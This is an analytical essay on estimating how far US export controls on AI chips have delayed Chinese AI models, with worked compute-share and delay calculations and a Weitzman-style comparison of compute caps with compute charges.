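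The estimate also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The model had not changed, but American companies had released new ones. An average over a year or more, like Epoch AI's, is therefore a better starting point for a causal estimate than any single ranking.

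### What else could cause the gap

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first controls, so the US was ahead before the controls could have had any effect. Public indexes can't show how the lag was changing then, because Epoch AI's data start in January 2023.

A country can also lag without a cap, since access to chips doesn't guarantee a place near the frontier. Mistral, a French company that can buy Nvidia's best chips, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while the version of DeepSeek-R1 released that month scored 142. However, one company is a weak comparison for a whole country.

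A lack of money could also explain Z.ai's gap. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. That would have paid for 3,500 H100s at $30,000 each if the company had bought nothing else, so lack of money may have limited it more than the controls did. But Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. If it can now raise far more capital, the same controls restrict it more than before, and more of its gap may be due to them.

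Talent is another candidate. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But Qian also says that a shortage of compute makes Chinese labs less attractive, because researchers there have less freedom to try new ideas. Comparing only labs with equally good staff would therefore remove part of the controls' effect along with the effect of talent.

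Data may matter more than it used to. Qian argues that Chinese and American labs pre-train on much the same internet text, but that China's industry for specialised post-training data is at a much earlier stage. Post-training took an estimated 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% in late 2026, so weak post-training data now limits capability more than it did.

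Company strategy could also contribute. Epoch AI observes that the US–China gap closely resembles the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Giving models away may leave a lab with less money to spend on the next one. But a lab may also have chosen openness because it was short of compute and wanted outside developers to help, in which case its openness is partly a result of the controls.

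### Chips that are already installed

A ban on chip sales doesn't switch off the chips a country already has. Suppose a lab wants to double its compute every year, and a cap stops all new purchases. If no chips wear out:

missing share of compute = 1 − 2^(−years since the cap)

The lab has all the compute it wants on the first day of the cap, but is 29% short after six months, 50% short after a year and 88% short after three years. Its models fall behind later than its compute does, because a model released six months after the cap began may have finished most of its training before then.

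The US controls took even longer to have an effect. Until October 2023 Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3 and R1, so R1's success in January 2025 was poor evidence about the effect of banning such chips. A RAND commentary from that month, summarised by Longterm Wiki, said that China was still using data centres built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while US companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. It argued that the real test would come when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expanding.

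Finding no effect in the first year therefore doesn't rule out a large effect later. Researchers would learn more by using the stock of chips and the growth in demand to predict when the shortage should appear, and then looking for a slowdown at that time.

Rented compute is different because customers lose it when a contract ends or a supplier cuts them off. The November 2026 rule could therefore affect Chinese models sooner than the earlier controls did, although the deadline for licensing existing rentals is not until February 2027.

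### Ways to estimate the effect

The simplest design compares the release dates and scores of Chinese models before and after a dated rule change. Its key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without the rule. The November 2026 rule is a good candidate because Moonshot depends heavily on foreign compute. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

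Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that the six-month gap between major models could grow to 12 months or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A 12-month gap would delay Kimi K4 from January 2027 to around mid-2027.

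Even if K4 is six months late, the rule may not explain the whole delay. American labs were making their models harder to distil at the same time, and Reuters' sources say this had slowed Moonshot too. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would therefore attribute to the chip rule a delay that had begun without it. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on a smaller existing model. Labs can respond to a shortage by changing what they build, which release dates alone would not show.

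Difference-in-differences tries to remove trends that affect everyone:

estimated effect = change in Chinese scores − change in comparison scores

Comparing the gains of Chinese and American models gives an estimate of the effect of the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20. In May 2025 the updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Chinese models gained 9.4 points and American models gained 12.1, so the estimated effect is −2.7 points, or about two months of progress.

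That calculation assumes that the two countries would have improved equally without the requirement. They might not have, because American spending on compute was growing quickly. It also assumes that the requirement didn't affect the comparison group, but American labs may have gained chips that Chinese firms couldn't buy, which would make the estimated loss too large. When Chinese labs copy American advances, the two groups move together, so if the controls have also sped up American research, the estimate becomes too small. The government promised to grant H20 licences again three months later, so it is unclear which policy's effect the 2.7 points would measure.

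Jin and colleagues use a more careful version of this design but measure a different outcome. They count how often developers copied, or "forked", software repositories on GitHub in the five weeks around four US policy events between 2022 and 2024. Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. They also compare language-model repositories with other kinds of software to account for general changes in how much Chinese developers used GitHub.

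The result suggests that the controls made open models more attractive in China. It doesn't show that Chinese models became better or worse, and five weeks is too short for a chip shortage to affect model training. The paper also infers a developer's country from the time of day, which could easily class Europeans as Chinese. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to the finances of Chinese companies under US export controls, so it doesn't measure AI capability either.

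A synthetic control compares China with a weighted average of other countries. The analyst chooses weights so that the average matches China's capability as closely as possible before the controls, and any later difference is the estimated effect. This method needs many countries with similar AI industries and several years of data from before the controls. Epoch AI's index has no scores from before October 2022, and few countries besides the US and China have trained models near the frontier. A mix of 58% o3 and 42% Mistral Medium 3 would match DeepSeek-R1's score in May 2025, but China had already been under controls for more than two years by then. Such a mix might help to study the 2026 rule, but not the controls as a whole.

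Comparing labs within China avoids many differences between countries. Moonshot mostly rents compute abroad, whereas DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If the November rule matters, Moonshot's progress should slow relative to DeepSeek's. This comparison assumes that the two would otherwise have progressed at the same rate, which may be wrong because the labs with the best researchers also tend to get the most chips, and Moonshot can learn from the models DeepSeek publishes. Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe, so losing its Asian suppliers may not reduce its total compute by much.

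This comparison needs figures for each lab's compute, which are scarce. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing performance. The paper suggests that US scrutiny may have made Chinese owners more secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. If so, data could be missing most often for the labs that best evaded the controls.

A structural model estimates how much compute a lab has, how much it would have had without the controls, and what score each amount would produce. It can explicitly include leaked chips, substitutes and installed stock, which makes it the most useful design for the US controls at present. Its key assumption is that the curve K describes what would happen to the capped lab, but a curve estimated from public data can be very misleading.

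Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute but scored almost a point lower. Even if software improved tenfold a year, progress between the two releases would explain only a three- to fourfold difference in compute. A curve fitted to these two models would therefore imply that more compute makes models worse. Comparing models from one family, which share most of their algorithms and data, gives a more credible estimate of how capability changes with compute, but the analyst then has to assume that the same relationship holds at other labs.

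No published study appears to have used any of these designs to estimate how much AI capability China has lost because of the controls. Until one does, a structural model with wide ranges is the best available method, and the delay to Kimi K4 will be a rare test of its predictions.

### What Chinese labs say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research on its next models.

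Both had reasons to blame chips. A shortage is a more flattering explanation for a lag than weaker research, and complaints might persuade Beijing to provide subsidies or allow more imports. But they also had reasons to keep quiet, since such statements could worry investors and customers and conflict with China's policy of technological self-reliance. The same applies to Reuters' anonymous source, who said capacity available in China couldn't make up for Moonshot's lost compute abroad.

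The statements are good evidence that the controls bind, especially because they come from several companies. Liang's statement also counts against the idea that DeepSeek simply lacked money. None of them includes an estimate of how much better the company's models would have been with more chips. Outsiders could check Lin's account if Alibaba disclosed how it divided its compute between customers and research before and after a rule change.

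### Two arguments that leave out the counterfactual

If Kimi K2.6 would have scored 157 without the controls instead of 152, the controls lowered its score by 5 points, however impressive the actual model was. A strong Chinese model therefore doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though commentators often treat it as proof. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the rules might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use compute more efficiently. The coverage of Bloomberg Intelligence's report in October 2026 also treated the 3% gap as a reason to question the controls.

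The gap between US and Chinese AI could have been just as large with free trade in chips, so its persistence doesn't prove that the controls work, as some argue. China was already behind before October 2022, and its longest measured lag ended in May 2024. Qian describes people in Washington who want stricter controls to extend the US lead. If the lead did widen after a new rule, an estimate of the rule's effect would still have to separate it from the effects of changes in spending, staff and distillation.

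The two arguments are not equally weak, because an observed gap limits how much capability China can have lost to the controls. If China would not have overtaken the US without the controls, and the controls have not made American models worse, China's loss can't exceed the gap. Under these assumptions, the controls had reduced the quality of Kimi K2.6 by at most about 8 points, or seven months of progress, as of April 2026. A strong Chinese model lowers this maximum, but it is not evidence of how many people China's labs can serve.

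To establish a minimum for the capability lost, an analyst needs evidence of something a lab would have done with more chips, such as a training run that it planned, could pay for and then cancelled. A persistent capability gap isn't enough. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times. If Moonshot can't replace that capacity elsewhere, comparing its training plans from before and after the deal fell through would show directly what the lost compute was for.

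## A full assessment worked through with numbers

At the end of 2025, China had about 2.5 million H100e of AI compute, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. If it would have had 4 million without the US controls on AI chips, the controls reduced its compute by 37%. Converting that reduction into a delay requires a growth rate. We can then use prices and test scores to check whether the estimated delay is plausible.

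This assessment covers all Chinese AI developers together on 31 December 2025. The counterfactual is a world in which the US never restricted AI chips. The table marks an input as estimated if someone has inferred it from partial evidence, and as assumed if the analyst has chosen it.

| Input | H100e | Range | Status | Running total as a share of 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 1.0–1.7 million | Estimated | 30% |
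| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million | Estimated | 47% |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.67 million | 0.5–1.8 million | Estimated | 63% |
| Uncapped demand | 4 million | 2–6 million | Assumed | – |

None of the four is a direct count. The first follows from Epoch AI's statement that nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling equals about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. ChinaTalk gets 1.36 million by adding 0.46 million of legal imports to 0.90 million of Chinese chips. It is most confident in the import figure because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

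The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's median. The rental figure is King's lower estimate, which dates from May 2026 and may be too high for December 2025. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the large rented clusters at about 1.2 million H100e in November 2026, and finds that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants had added about 0.7 million since January. Subtracting those additions leaves about 0.5 million, the low end of the range.

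We can roughly check the total of 1.86 million H100e for chips inside China, including smuggled ones, against an official figure. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's count, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones.

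### From a share of compute to a delay

Suppose a country's effective compute would grow by a factor g each year without a cap, and the cap leaves it with a constant share of that amount. It reaches today's uncapped level after t years, when share × g^t = 1. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With half the compute and fourfold growth, the delay is six months, because compute doubles in that time.

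The growth rate should include shared software improvements, since they help a capped developer reach a given capability sooner. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects the economy, likewise treats effective compute as the main input to AI capability. It acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores differences between large and small scales.

The shares above refer to stocks of chips, so g should be the yearly growth in those stocks. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest figure in its *AI chips* is 2.6-fold in a year. The 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute budgets that Gundlach and colleagues cite is a common choice for g, but it describes training runs for notable models. For software, an older estimate is threefold a year, and the central estimate in *A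 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is sixfold.

| Yearly growth in compute × software | Legal and domestic chips (30%) | With smuggling (47%) | With smuggling and rental (63%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 × 1 | 10.2 months | 6.5 months | 3.9 months |
| 4.1 × 3 | 5.8 months | 3.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 2.6 × 1 | 15.1 months | 9.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 2.6 × 3 | 7.0 months | 4.5 months | 2.7 months |
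| 2.6 × 6 | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 2.0 months |

The central estimate is two months, shown at the bottom right. Slower compute growth lengthens the delay and faster software progress shortens it, so updating both rates gives a result close to the one in the second row.

An independent calculation supports a growth rate of about this size. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which should give the US labs a 13-month lead. Under the formula, a 16-fold gap equals 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, compared with 15.6-fold in the last row of the table.

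The same estimate also gives the cap's effect on the US lead. If Chinese labs had held 1/0.63 (about 1.6) times as much compute as they did, the US advantage would have been tenfold instead of 16-fold, and the implied lead would have been 11 months instead of 13.

In the last row, smuggling appears to shorten China's delay by 1.9 months and rental by only 1.3, although the two channels add almost the same number of chips. They differ only because smuggling comes first in the table, and the first half-million chips added to a small stock reduce the delay more than the next half-million. An analyst who wants to estimate each channel's effect should calculate it with the channels in both orders.

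ChinaTalk's study of the rental rule uses a similar measure, "months of compute delay", but leaves out software. It estimates that rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train its best models. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software doesn't improve, the formula gives a delay of 5.1 months for losing all the rented compute at once. In ChinaTalk's model, stopping each additional tenth of the rented compute adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, which suggests more than ten months for all of it. That figure is probably higher because it includes rented capacity that China would otherwise have added by then.

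These are delays in compute, and ChinaTalk expects the delays in capability to be smaller. With sixfold software progress, losing a third of the compute delays capability by 1.8 months, compared with 5.1 months for compute. Anyone quoting a delay should therefore specify whether it refers to compute or to capability.

The formula also assumes that the capped country's compute grows as fast as it would have without the cap. If China's compute had stopped growing at the end of 2025 while shared software kept improving sixfold a year, China would have taken 3.1 months, rather than 2.0, to reach the level it would otherwise have had on that date. scaling01 defines a gap in this forward-looking way, as the time one country needs to develop another's capabilities. Looking back instead to when the uncapped country would have had today's compute still gives two months. The two answers differ whenever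 a cap is getting tighter or looser.

The two-month estimate could also be too low for the largest training runs, because not every chip suits them. Epoch AI studied Chinese job postings and found that labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. If 0.46 million of the 1.2 million were legal imports, the other 0.74 million were Chinese chips. Without the Chinese chips, China had 45% of its uncapped compute, which implies a delay of 3.5 months. The true delay depends on how far labs could free their American chips for training by using Chinese ones to serve customers.

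### How much China would have bought

The assumed uncapped demand of 4 million H100e is a fifth of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds about 5 million. The next table varies the demand figure, includes smuggled and rented chips, and still assumes that effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year.

| Uncapped demand | Share of world total | China's share of its uncapped compute | Delay |
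|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 10% | 127% | None |
| 3 million | 15% | 84% | 0.7 months |
| 4 million | 20% | 63% | 2.0 months |
| 6 million | 30% | 42% | 3.8 months |

As with the earlier leakage rates above 100%, a share of 127% suggests that demand was higher than 2 million or that the supply figures are too high.

Spending data support an estimate in the lower part of the range. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the main US cloud companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and the main Chinese ones $102 billion. The Chinese companies' share of the combined total is 12%, and 12% of 20 million is 2.4 million. But the Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought the best chips, so this figure partly reflects the cap itself.

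The best evidence for a higher number is a pair of requests from ByteDance and Alibaba. According to ChinaTalk, they applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without action. Adding those chips to the 2.53 million H100e that China had gives 3.65 million. However, the requests may have covered several years of expansion, and companies that expect a regulator to cut their request have a reason to ask for more than they need.

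ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate of 2.8 million H100e isn't an estimate of uncapped demand, because it is based on the work that Chinese AI systems did under the cap. Using it here would give a share of 90% and make almost any cap look mild.

World supply also limits what China could have bought. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that American companies are short of chips too, and that Amazon doesn't expect to meet its cloud customers' demand this year or next. Chinese orders for another 1.47 million H100e would therefore have raised prices, so demand should be what Chinese companies would have bought at those higher prices.

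Most of the chips China didn't get went to American buyers. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the US, or about 14.4 million of the 20 million. If American buyers would have had 1.47 million fewer without the controls, the formula suggests the controls moved them ahead by half a month. An assessment of the US lead would add this half month to the two months China lost.

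### Efficiency gains and double counting

If the cap leads Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently than they otherwise would, and others don't benefit, the gain multiplies their share:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (share × specific gain)) ÷ ln(g)

A specific gain of 25% would reduce the central estimate from two months to one. A gain of 58% would reduce it to zero, since 0.63 × 1.58 is about 1. If scarcity led Chinese labs to improve their software 20% a year faster than everyone else, their gain would reach 58% in two and a half years.

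There are good reasons to doubt this happened. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find software improvements faster. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found could even put the specific gain below 1. Epoch AI argues that borrowed ideas are unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because even a lab that copies a method immediately may need about three months for a new training run.

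But that last argument is about the whole gap between rich and poor labs. An efficiency gain of only 1.6-fold would offset the cap, so it could cancel the effect of the controls and still leave China well behind the US.

Distillation is the easiest thing to count wrongly here. The Institute for Progress estimates that it recovers 6.5 of the 13 months by which Chinese labs should trail, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. Chinese labs would probably have distilled American models even with 4 million H100e, so the fourfold gain applies with or without the controls and cancels out. Multiplying China's 63% by four would count the gain only with the controls, and the resulting 253% would wrongly imply that the controls had more than doubled China's effective compute.

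The effect of distillation cancels completely only if distillation multiplies a lab's effective compute by the same factor whatever the size of the gap. If it closes half of any gap, it also halves the part caused by the cap, so the two-month delay becomes one month. The published estimate is consistent with both possibilities because it describes a single gap. Comparing labs at different distances from the frontier would help show which is right.

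Rental can cause a similar error. Many companies rent chips by choice, so uncapped demand must include the chips Chinese companies would have rented without the cap. Suppose the 4 million covers only chips they would have owned, and they would have rented another 0.5 million. Counting actual rentals in the supply but leaving this 0.5 million out of the demand gives the earlier share of 2.53 ÷ 4, or 63%. Including it lowers the share to 2.53 ÷ 4.5, or 56%, and raises the delay from 2.0 months to 2.5.

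### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The range for software progress is Epoch AI's 80% interval, described earlier.

| Input | Status | Central value | Range | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped demand | Assumed | 4 million | 2–6 million | 0–3.8 months |
| Specific efficiency gain | Assumed | 1 | 0.8–1.5 | 0.2–3.0 months |
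| Shared software progress | Estimated | 6× a year | 2–50× | 1.1–3.3 months |
| Smuggled chips | Estimated | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million | 0.6–2.7 months |
| Rented chips | Estimated | 0.67 million | 0.5–1.8 million | 0.4–2.3 months |
| Legal and domestic chips | Estimated | 1.2 million | 1.0–1.7 million | 1.2–2.4 months |
| Growth of compute | Estimated | 2.6× a year | 2.5–4.1× | 1.7–2.0 months |

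The two assumed inputs affect the estimate most, although researchers have put much more effort into counting smuggled chips. Someone with a month to improve the estimate would improve it most by studying Chinese companies' order books and investment plans. This ranking depends on how wide a range each input is given, and the ranges for the two assumed inputs are a matter of judgement. If better evidence narrowed the range for demand to between 3.5 and 4.5 million, software progress and smuggling would both matter more than demand.

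Changing one input at a time also doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. If demand were 6 million chips, 0.29 million chips were smuggled and software progress were twofold a year, China would have had 36% of its uncapped compute and a delay of 7.4 months. A simulation that draws all the inputs at random would show how likely such combinations are, but it would need a probability distribution for uncapped demand, and that would be mostly guesswork.

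### Checking against prices and models

The price-gap formula gives a second estimate of China's share that doesn't require a chip count. In late 2025, B300 servers cost about 1.2 times as much in China as in the US, which implies a share of 83% with an elasticity of 1, rather than 63%. Epoch AI's smuggling study reports resale prices up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, and this larger mark-up implies a share of 50% to 67%.

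The 63% from the chip counts is within the second range but well below the first figure of 83%. If the 83% and the supply figures are both right, uncapped demand was only about 3 million H100e and the delay was 0.8 months. The counts may instead have missed a lot of smuggled or rented compute. The elasticity could also be wrong, but it would have to be 2.5 to reconcile a price ratio of 1.2 with a share of 63%.

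If prices had instead implied a much lower share than the counts, the likely explanations would be higher demand than assumed, overcounted leakage, or chips sitting idle while other companies paid high prices. Prices mainly reflect the current market, while the chip counts cover several years of purchases, so a better test would compare the price gap in 2025 with the share of that year's demand that Chinese companies met.

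The delay can be compared with the observed gap between American and Chinese models, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023. In an estimate closer to the date of this assessment, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models trailed leading closed models by six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. If the controls caused two months of that gap, other causes, such as the lead that the US already had in 2022, would account for the remaining four to eight.

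If the estimated delay is longer than the observed gap between the US and China, the estimate may be too high, because the controls can't have set China back by more than the gap unless China would otherwise have overtaken the US. The earlier table's estimate of 15.1 months, which leaves out smuggling, rental and software progress, is longer than the largest gap Epoch AI has measured.

Distillation complicates this check because it has already shortened the observed gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. An analyst who leaves out distillation should compare the calculated delay with this larger gap. The gap of up to nine months that Tom's Hardware discussed in November 2026 can't be used to check an estimate for 2025 because it reflects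 new safeguards against distillation and new rental limits.

### A template for reporting the result

Readers can't interpret a delay of "two months" unless they know what it is compared with. A published estimate should include at least the entries below, which are filled in for this assessment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose capability | All Chinese AI developers together, with no separate estimate for the best-supplied lab |
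| Date | 31 December 2025 |
| Counterfactual | No US limits on AI chips, with the same distillation and shared software progress |
| Result | 63% of uncapped compute, a capability-equivalent cut of 37% if all chips are equally useful, and a delay of about two months |
| Range | About 1–4 months if uncapped demand was 3–6 million H100e, and 0–7 months if several inputs are wrong together |
| Main assumption | Uncapped demand of 4 million H100e, including rental |
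| What would change the answer | Chinese companies' purchase plans, cloud companies' records of Chinese customers, or proof that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient |

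## Caps compared with charges on compute

A government can reduce developers' use of compute by capping it, or by putting a charge on it and letting each developer decide how much to buy. A cap fixes the quantity, so an analyst has to estimate how much more than the market price developers would have paid for another chip. A charge sets that difference in advance, and the analyst has to estimate how many fewer chips developers will buy.

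### When a cap and a charge match

The lab in the earlier example wants 5,000 chips at $30,000 each and would pay $72,500 for its 751st. A charge of $42,500 per chip would raise the price to $72,500 and limit the lab to 750 chips, just as a cap of 750 would. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that a regulator who knows everything about costs and benefits can match any quantity limit with a price that gives the same result.

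A cap and a charge no longer have the same effect when the government misjudges demand. The table shows what happens if each chip is worth $10,000 more to the lab than the government expected, or $5,000 less.

| Value of a chip to the lab | Chips under the cap | Value of one more chip under the cap | Chips under the charge | Value of one more chip under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 750 | $72,500 | 750 | $72,500 |
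| $10,000 higher | 750 | $82,500 | 1,750 | $72,500 |
| $5,000 lower | 750 | $67,500 | 250 | $72,500 |

Growing demand has the same effect over time. If each chip becomes worth $10,000 more to the lab every year, the lab adds 1,000 chips a year under the charge. Under the cap, it stays at 750 chips, and the most it would pay for another rises by $10,000 a year.

Market power also changes which charge has the same effect as a cap. Suppose a single company sells the chips, sets its own price, and spends $30,000 to supply each one. Without any policy, it maximizes its profit by selling the lab 2,500 chips at $55,000 each. Under a cap of 750 chips, it raises the price to $72,500 and keeps the whole $42,500 margin. If the government instead charged $42,500 per chip, the company would still add its own mark-up, and sales would fall to 375. A charge of $35,000 would be enough to reduce sales to 750.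 Nvidia has some competitors, so the right charge for its chips is probably between those two charges.

### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman asked which policy works better when the regulator has to choose one number before it knows the costs. In his model, q is the amount of something good, such as clean air. For a compute policy, q is therefore the amount of compute that developers give up. The cost is what they lose by giving it up, and the benefit is the harm that the world avoids. Near the regulator's target, q̂, both marginal curves are roughly straight lines:

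marginal cost = m + θ + C″ × (q − q̂)

marginal benefit = m + B″ × (q − q̂)

Here m is the value at which the regulator expects the two lines to cross. The cost shock, θ, has mean zero and variance σ². Developers observe it, but the regulator doesn't. C″ is positive because each further chip developers give up costs them more than the last, and B″ is negative because each one prevents less harm.

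Under a cap, developers give up q̂ units of compute regardless of the shock θ. Under a charge of m per unit, they give up compute until giving up another unit would cost them m, so they give up q̂ − θ/C″ in total. If compute is more valuable than the regulator expected, θ is positive and they give up less than under the cap.

This flexibility saves developers money, because they cut back least when cutting back is expensive. The average saving is σ²/(2C″). But the amount given up now varies, and when marginal benefits fall, giving up too little does more harm than giving up too much prevents. The average loss from this is σ² × (−B″)/(2C″²). Subtracting the loss from the saving gives Weitzman's result:

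advantage of a charge = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)

With σ² and C″ both equal to 1, the advantage depends only on B″:

| B″ | Advantage of a charge | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.25 | Charge |
| −1 | 0 | Either |
| −3 | −1 | Cap |

A charge is better when marginal benefits are flatter than marginal costs, and a cap is better when marginal benefits are steeper. A larger σ² increases the advantage of the better policy but doesn't change which policy is better. Uncertainty about the benefits drops out of the formula if it is unrelated to the cost shock, because it then causes the same loss under both policies.

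Weitzman thought quantity limits were the more cautious choice when the slopes themselves are uncertain. If the regulator doesn't know how strongly producers respond to a price, the loss term is multiplied by 1 + δ², where δ² is the variance of that response relative to its average. With B″ = −0.5 and δ² = 1, the charge's advantage over a cap falls from 0.25 to zero. This correction matters for compute because the elasticity of Chinese demand for chips could plausibly be from 0.5 to 2.

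The formula also treats developers' cost curve as fixed, although developers can change it by investing. Storrøsten (2014), in *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure*, finds that companies facing a fixed price choose technology that makes their output easier to adjust, so the quantity varies more than is good for society. A lab facing a compute charge might similarly rely on short rental contracts so it could expand quickly when compute became more valuable. In Storrøsten's numerical example, based on Europe's carbon market, this effect is a significant point in favour of quantity limits.

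### Two views of AI risk

If harm jumps once models pass some level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then B″ is strongly negative near the compute needed to reach that level, and a cap is better than a charge under the formula. Weitzman gives similar examples, including the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an attacker.

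If harm rises gradually, as it might with fraud or spam, each extra chip does about as much harm as the last, so B″ is close to zero and a charge is better. According to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. If every step adds the same harm, the harm per extra chip falls as the total grows, which would make B″ positive. At B″ = +0.5, the advantage of a charge rises to 0.75.

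However, the steep view supports a cap only if the regulator knows roughly where the jump is. Suppose it could be anywhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with each doubling equally likely to cross it. That range spans about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of causing the harm. Expected harm therefore rises gradually, even though the actual harm would come all at once. The regulator can act only on expected harm, so a charge could do as well as a cap.

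On the gradual view, the argument for a charge assumes that the value of compute and the danger of using it vary independently, but for AI they probably don't. If a new training method makes models much more capable, developers will want more compute at the same time as the models become more dangerous. Under a charge, they would use more compute when society most needed them to limit their use. Weitzman's formula for this case subtracts the covariance of the two shocks, divided by C″, from the charge's advantage. With B″ = −0.5, a covariance of 0.25 cancels that advantage entirely.

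*Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) says nobody has shown that a correlation between the cost of a restriction and the harm it prevents matters in practice. But the paper is about environmental policy, where the cost of a cleaner power station has little to do with the harm from smoke. With AI, greater capability raises both profit and risk, which is a good reason to prefer a cap even if harm rises gradually.

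Economists' usual preference for carbon taxes may therefore not apply to compute. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) simulated global climate policy and estimated that the best tax would be worth $337 billion and the best permit system $69 billion. Taxes do better because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide in the air. Five or ten years of emissions add only a little to that total, so the harm from one more tonne hardly changes in that time. The world's stock of AI computing capacity, by contrast, recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about 60% of it was less than a year old. Misjudging demand for one year could therefore change the total a great deal.

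A charge has another advantage when there are many developers, because those that value compute least cut back most. If ten developers have independent cost shocks, the charge's advantage in the last row of the table rises from −1 to +0.35. If their shocks are identical, it stays at −1. The leading labs use similar methods and hardware, so their shocks are probably closer to identical. The comparison also assumes each developer has a fixed quota, and trading quotas would remove much of this advantage.

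### What happens when software improves

Weitzman's cap fixes the thing that matters, but a compute cap doesn't fix capability. If better software cuts the compute needed for any model to a quarter, 750 chips can do the work of 3,000. The effect of a charge depends on the elasticity of demand, e. Each chip now provides four times as much effective compute for the same price, so demand for effective compute rises by a factor of 4^e:

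| Elasticity | Chips under a fixed charge | Effective compute under a fixed charge | Effective compute under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5× | 2× | 4× |
| 1 | 1× | 4× | 4× |
| 2 | 4× | 16× | 4× |

A charge can restrain capability better than a cap that still binds when demand responds weakly to price, but it does much worse when demand responds strongly. The table assumes the full price of a chip stays the same.

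If software becomes four times as efficient, the government would have to cut the cap to a quarter or quadruple the full price of chips, including the charge, to keep effective compute constant. For a $30,000 chip with a $30,000 charge, that means raising the charge to $210,000. Either way, the government has to know how fast software is improving, and estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

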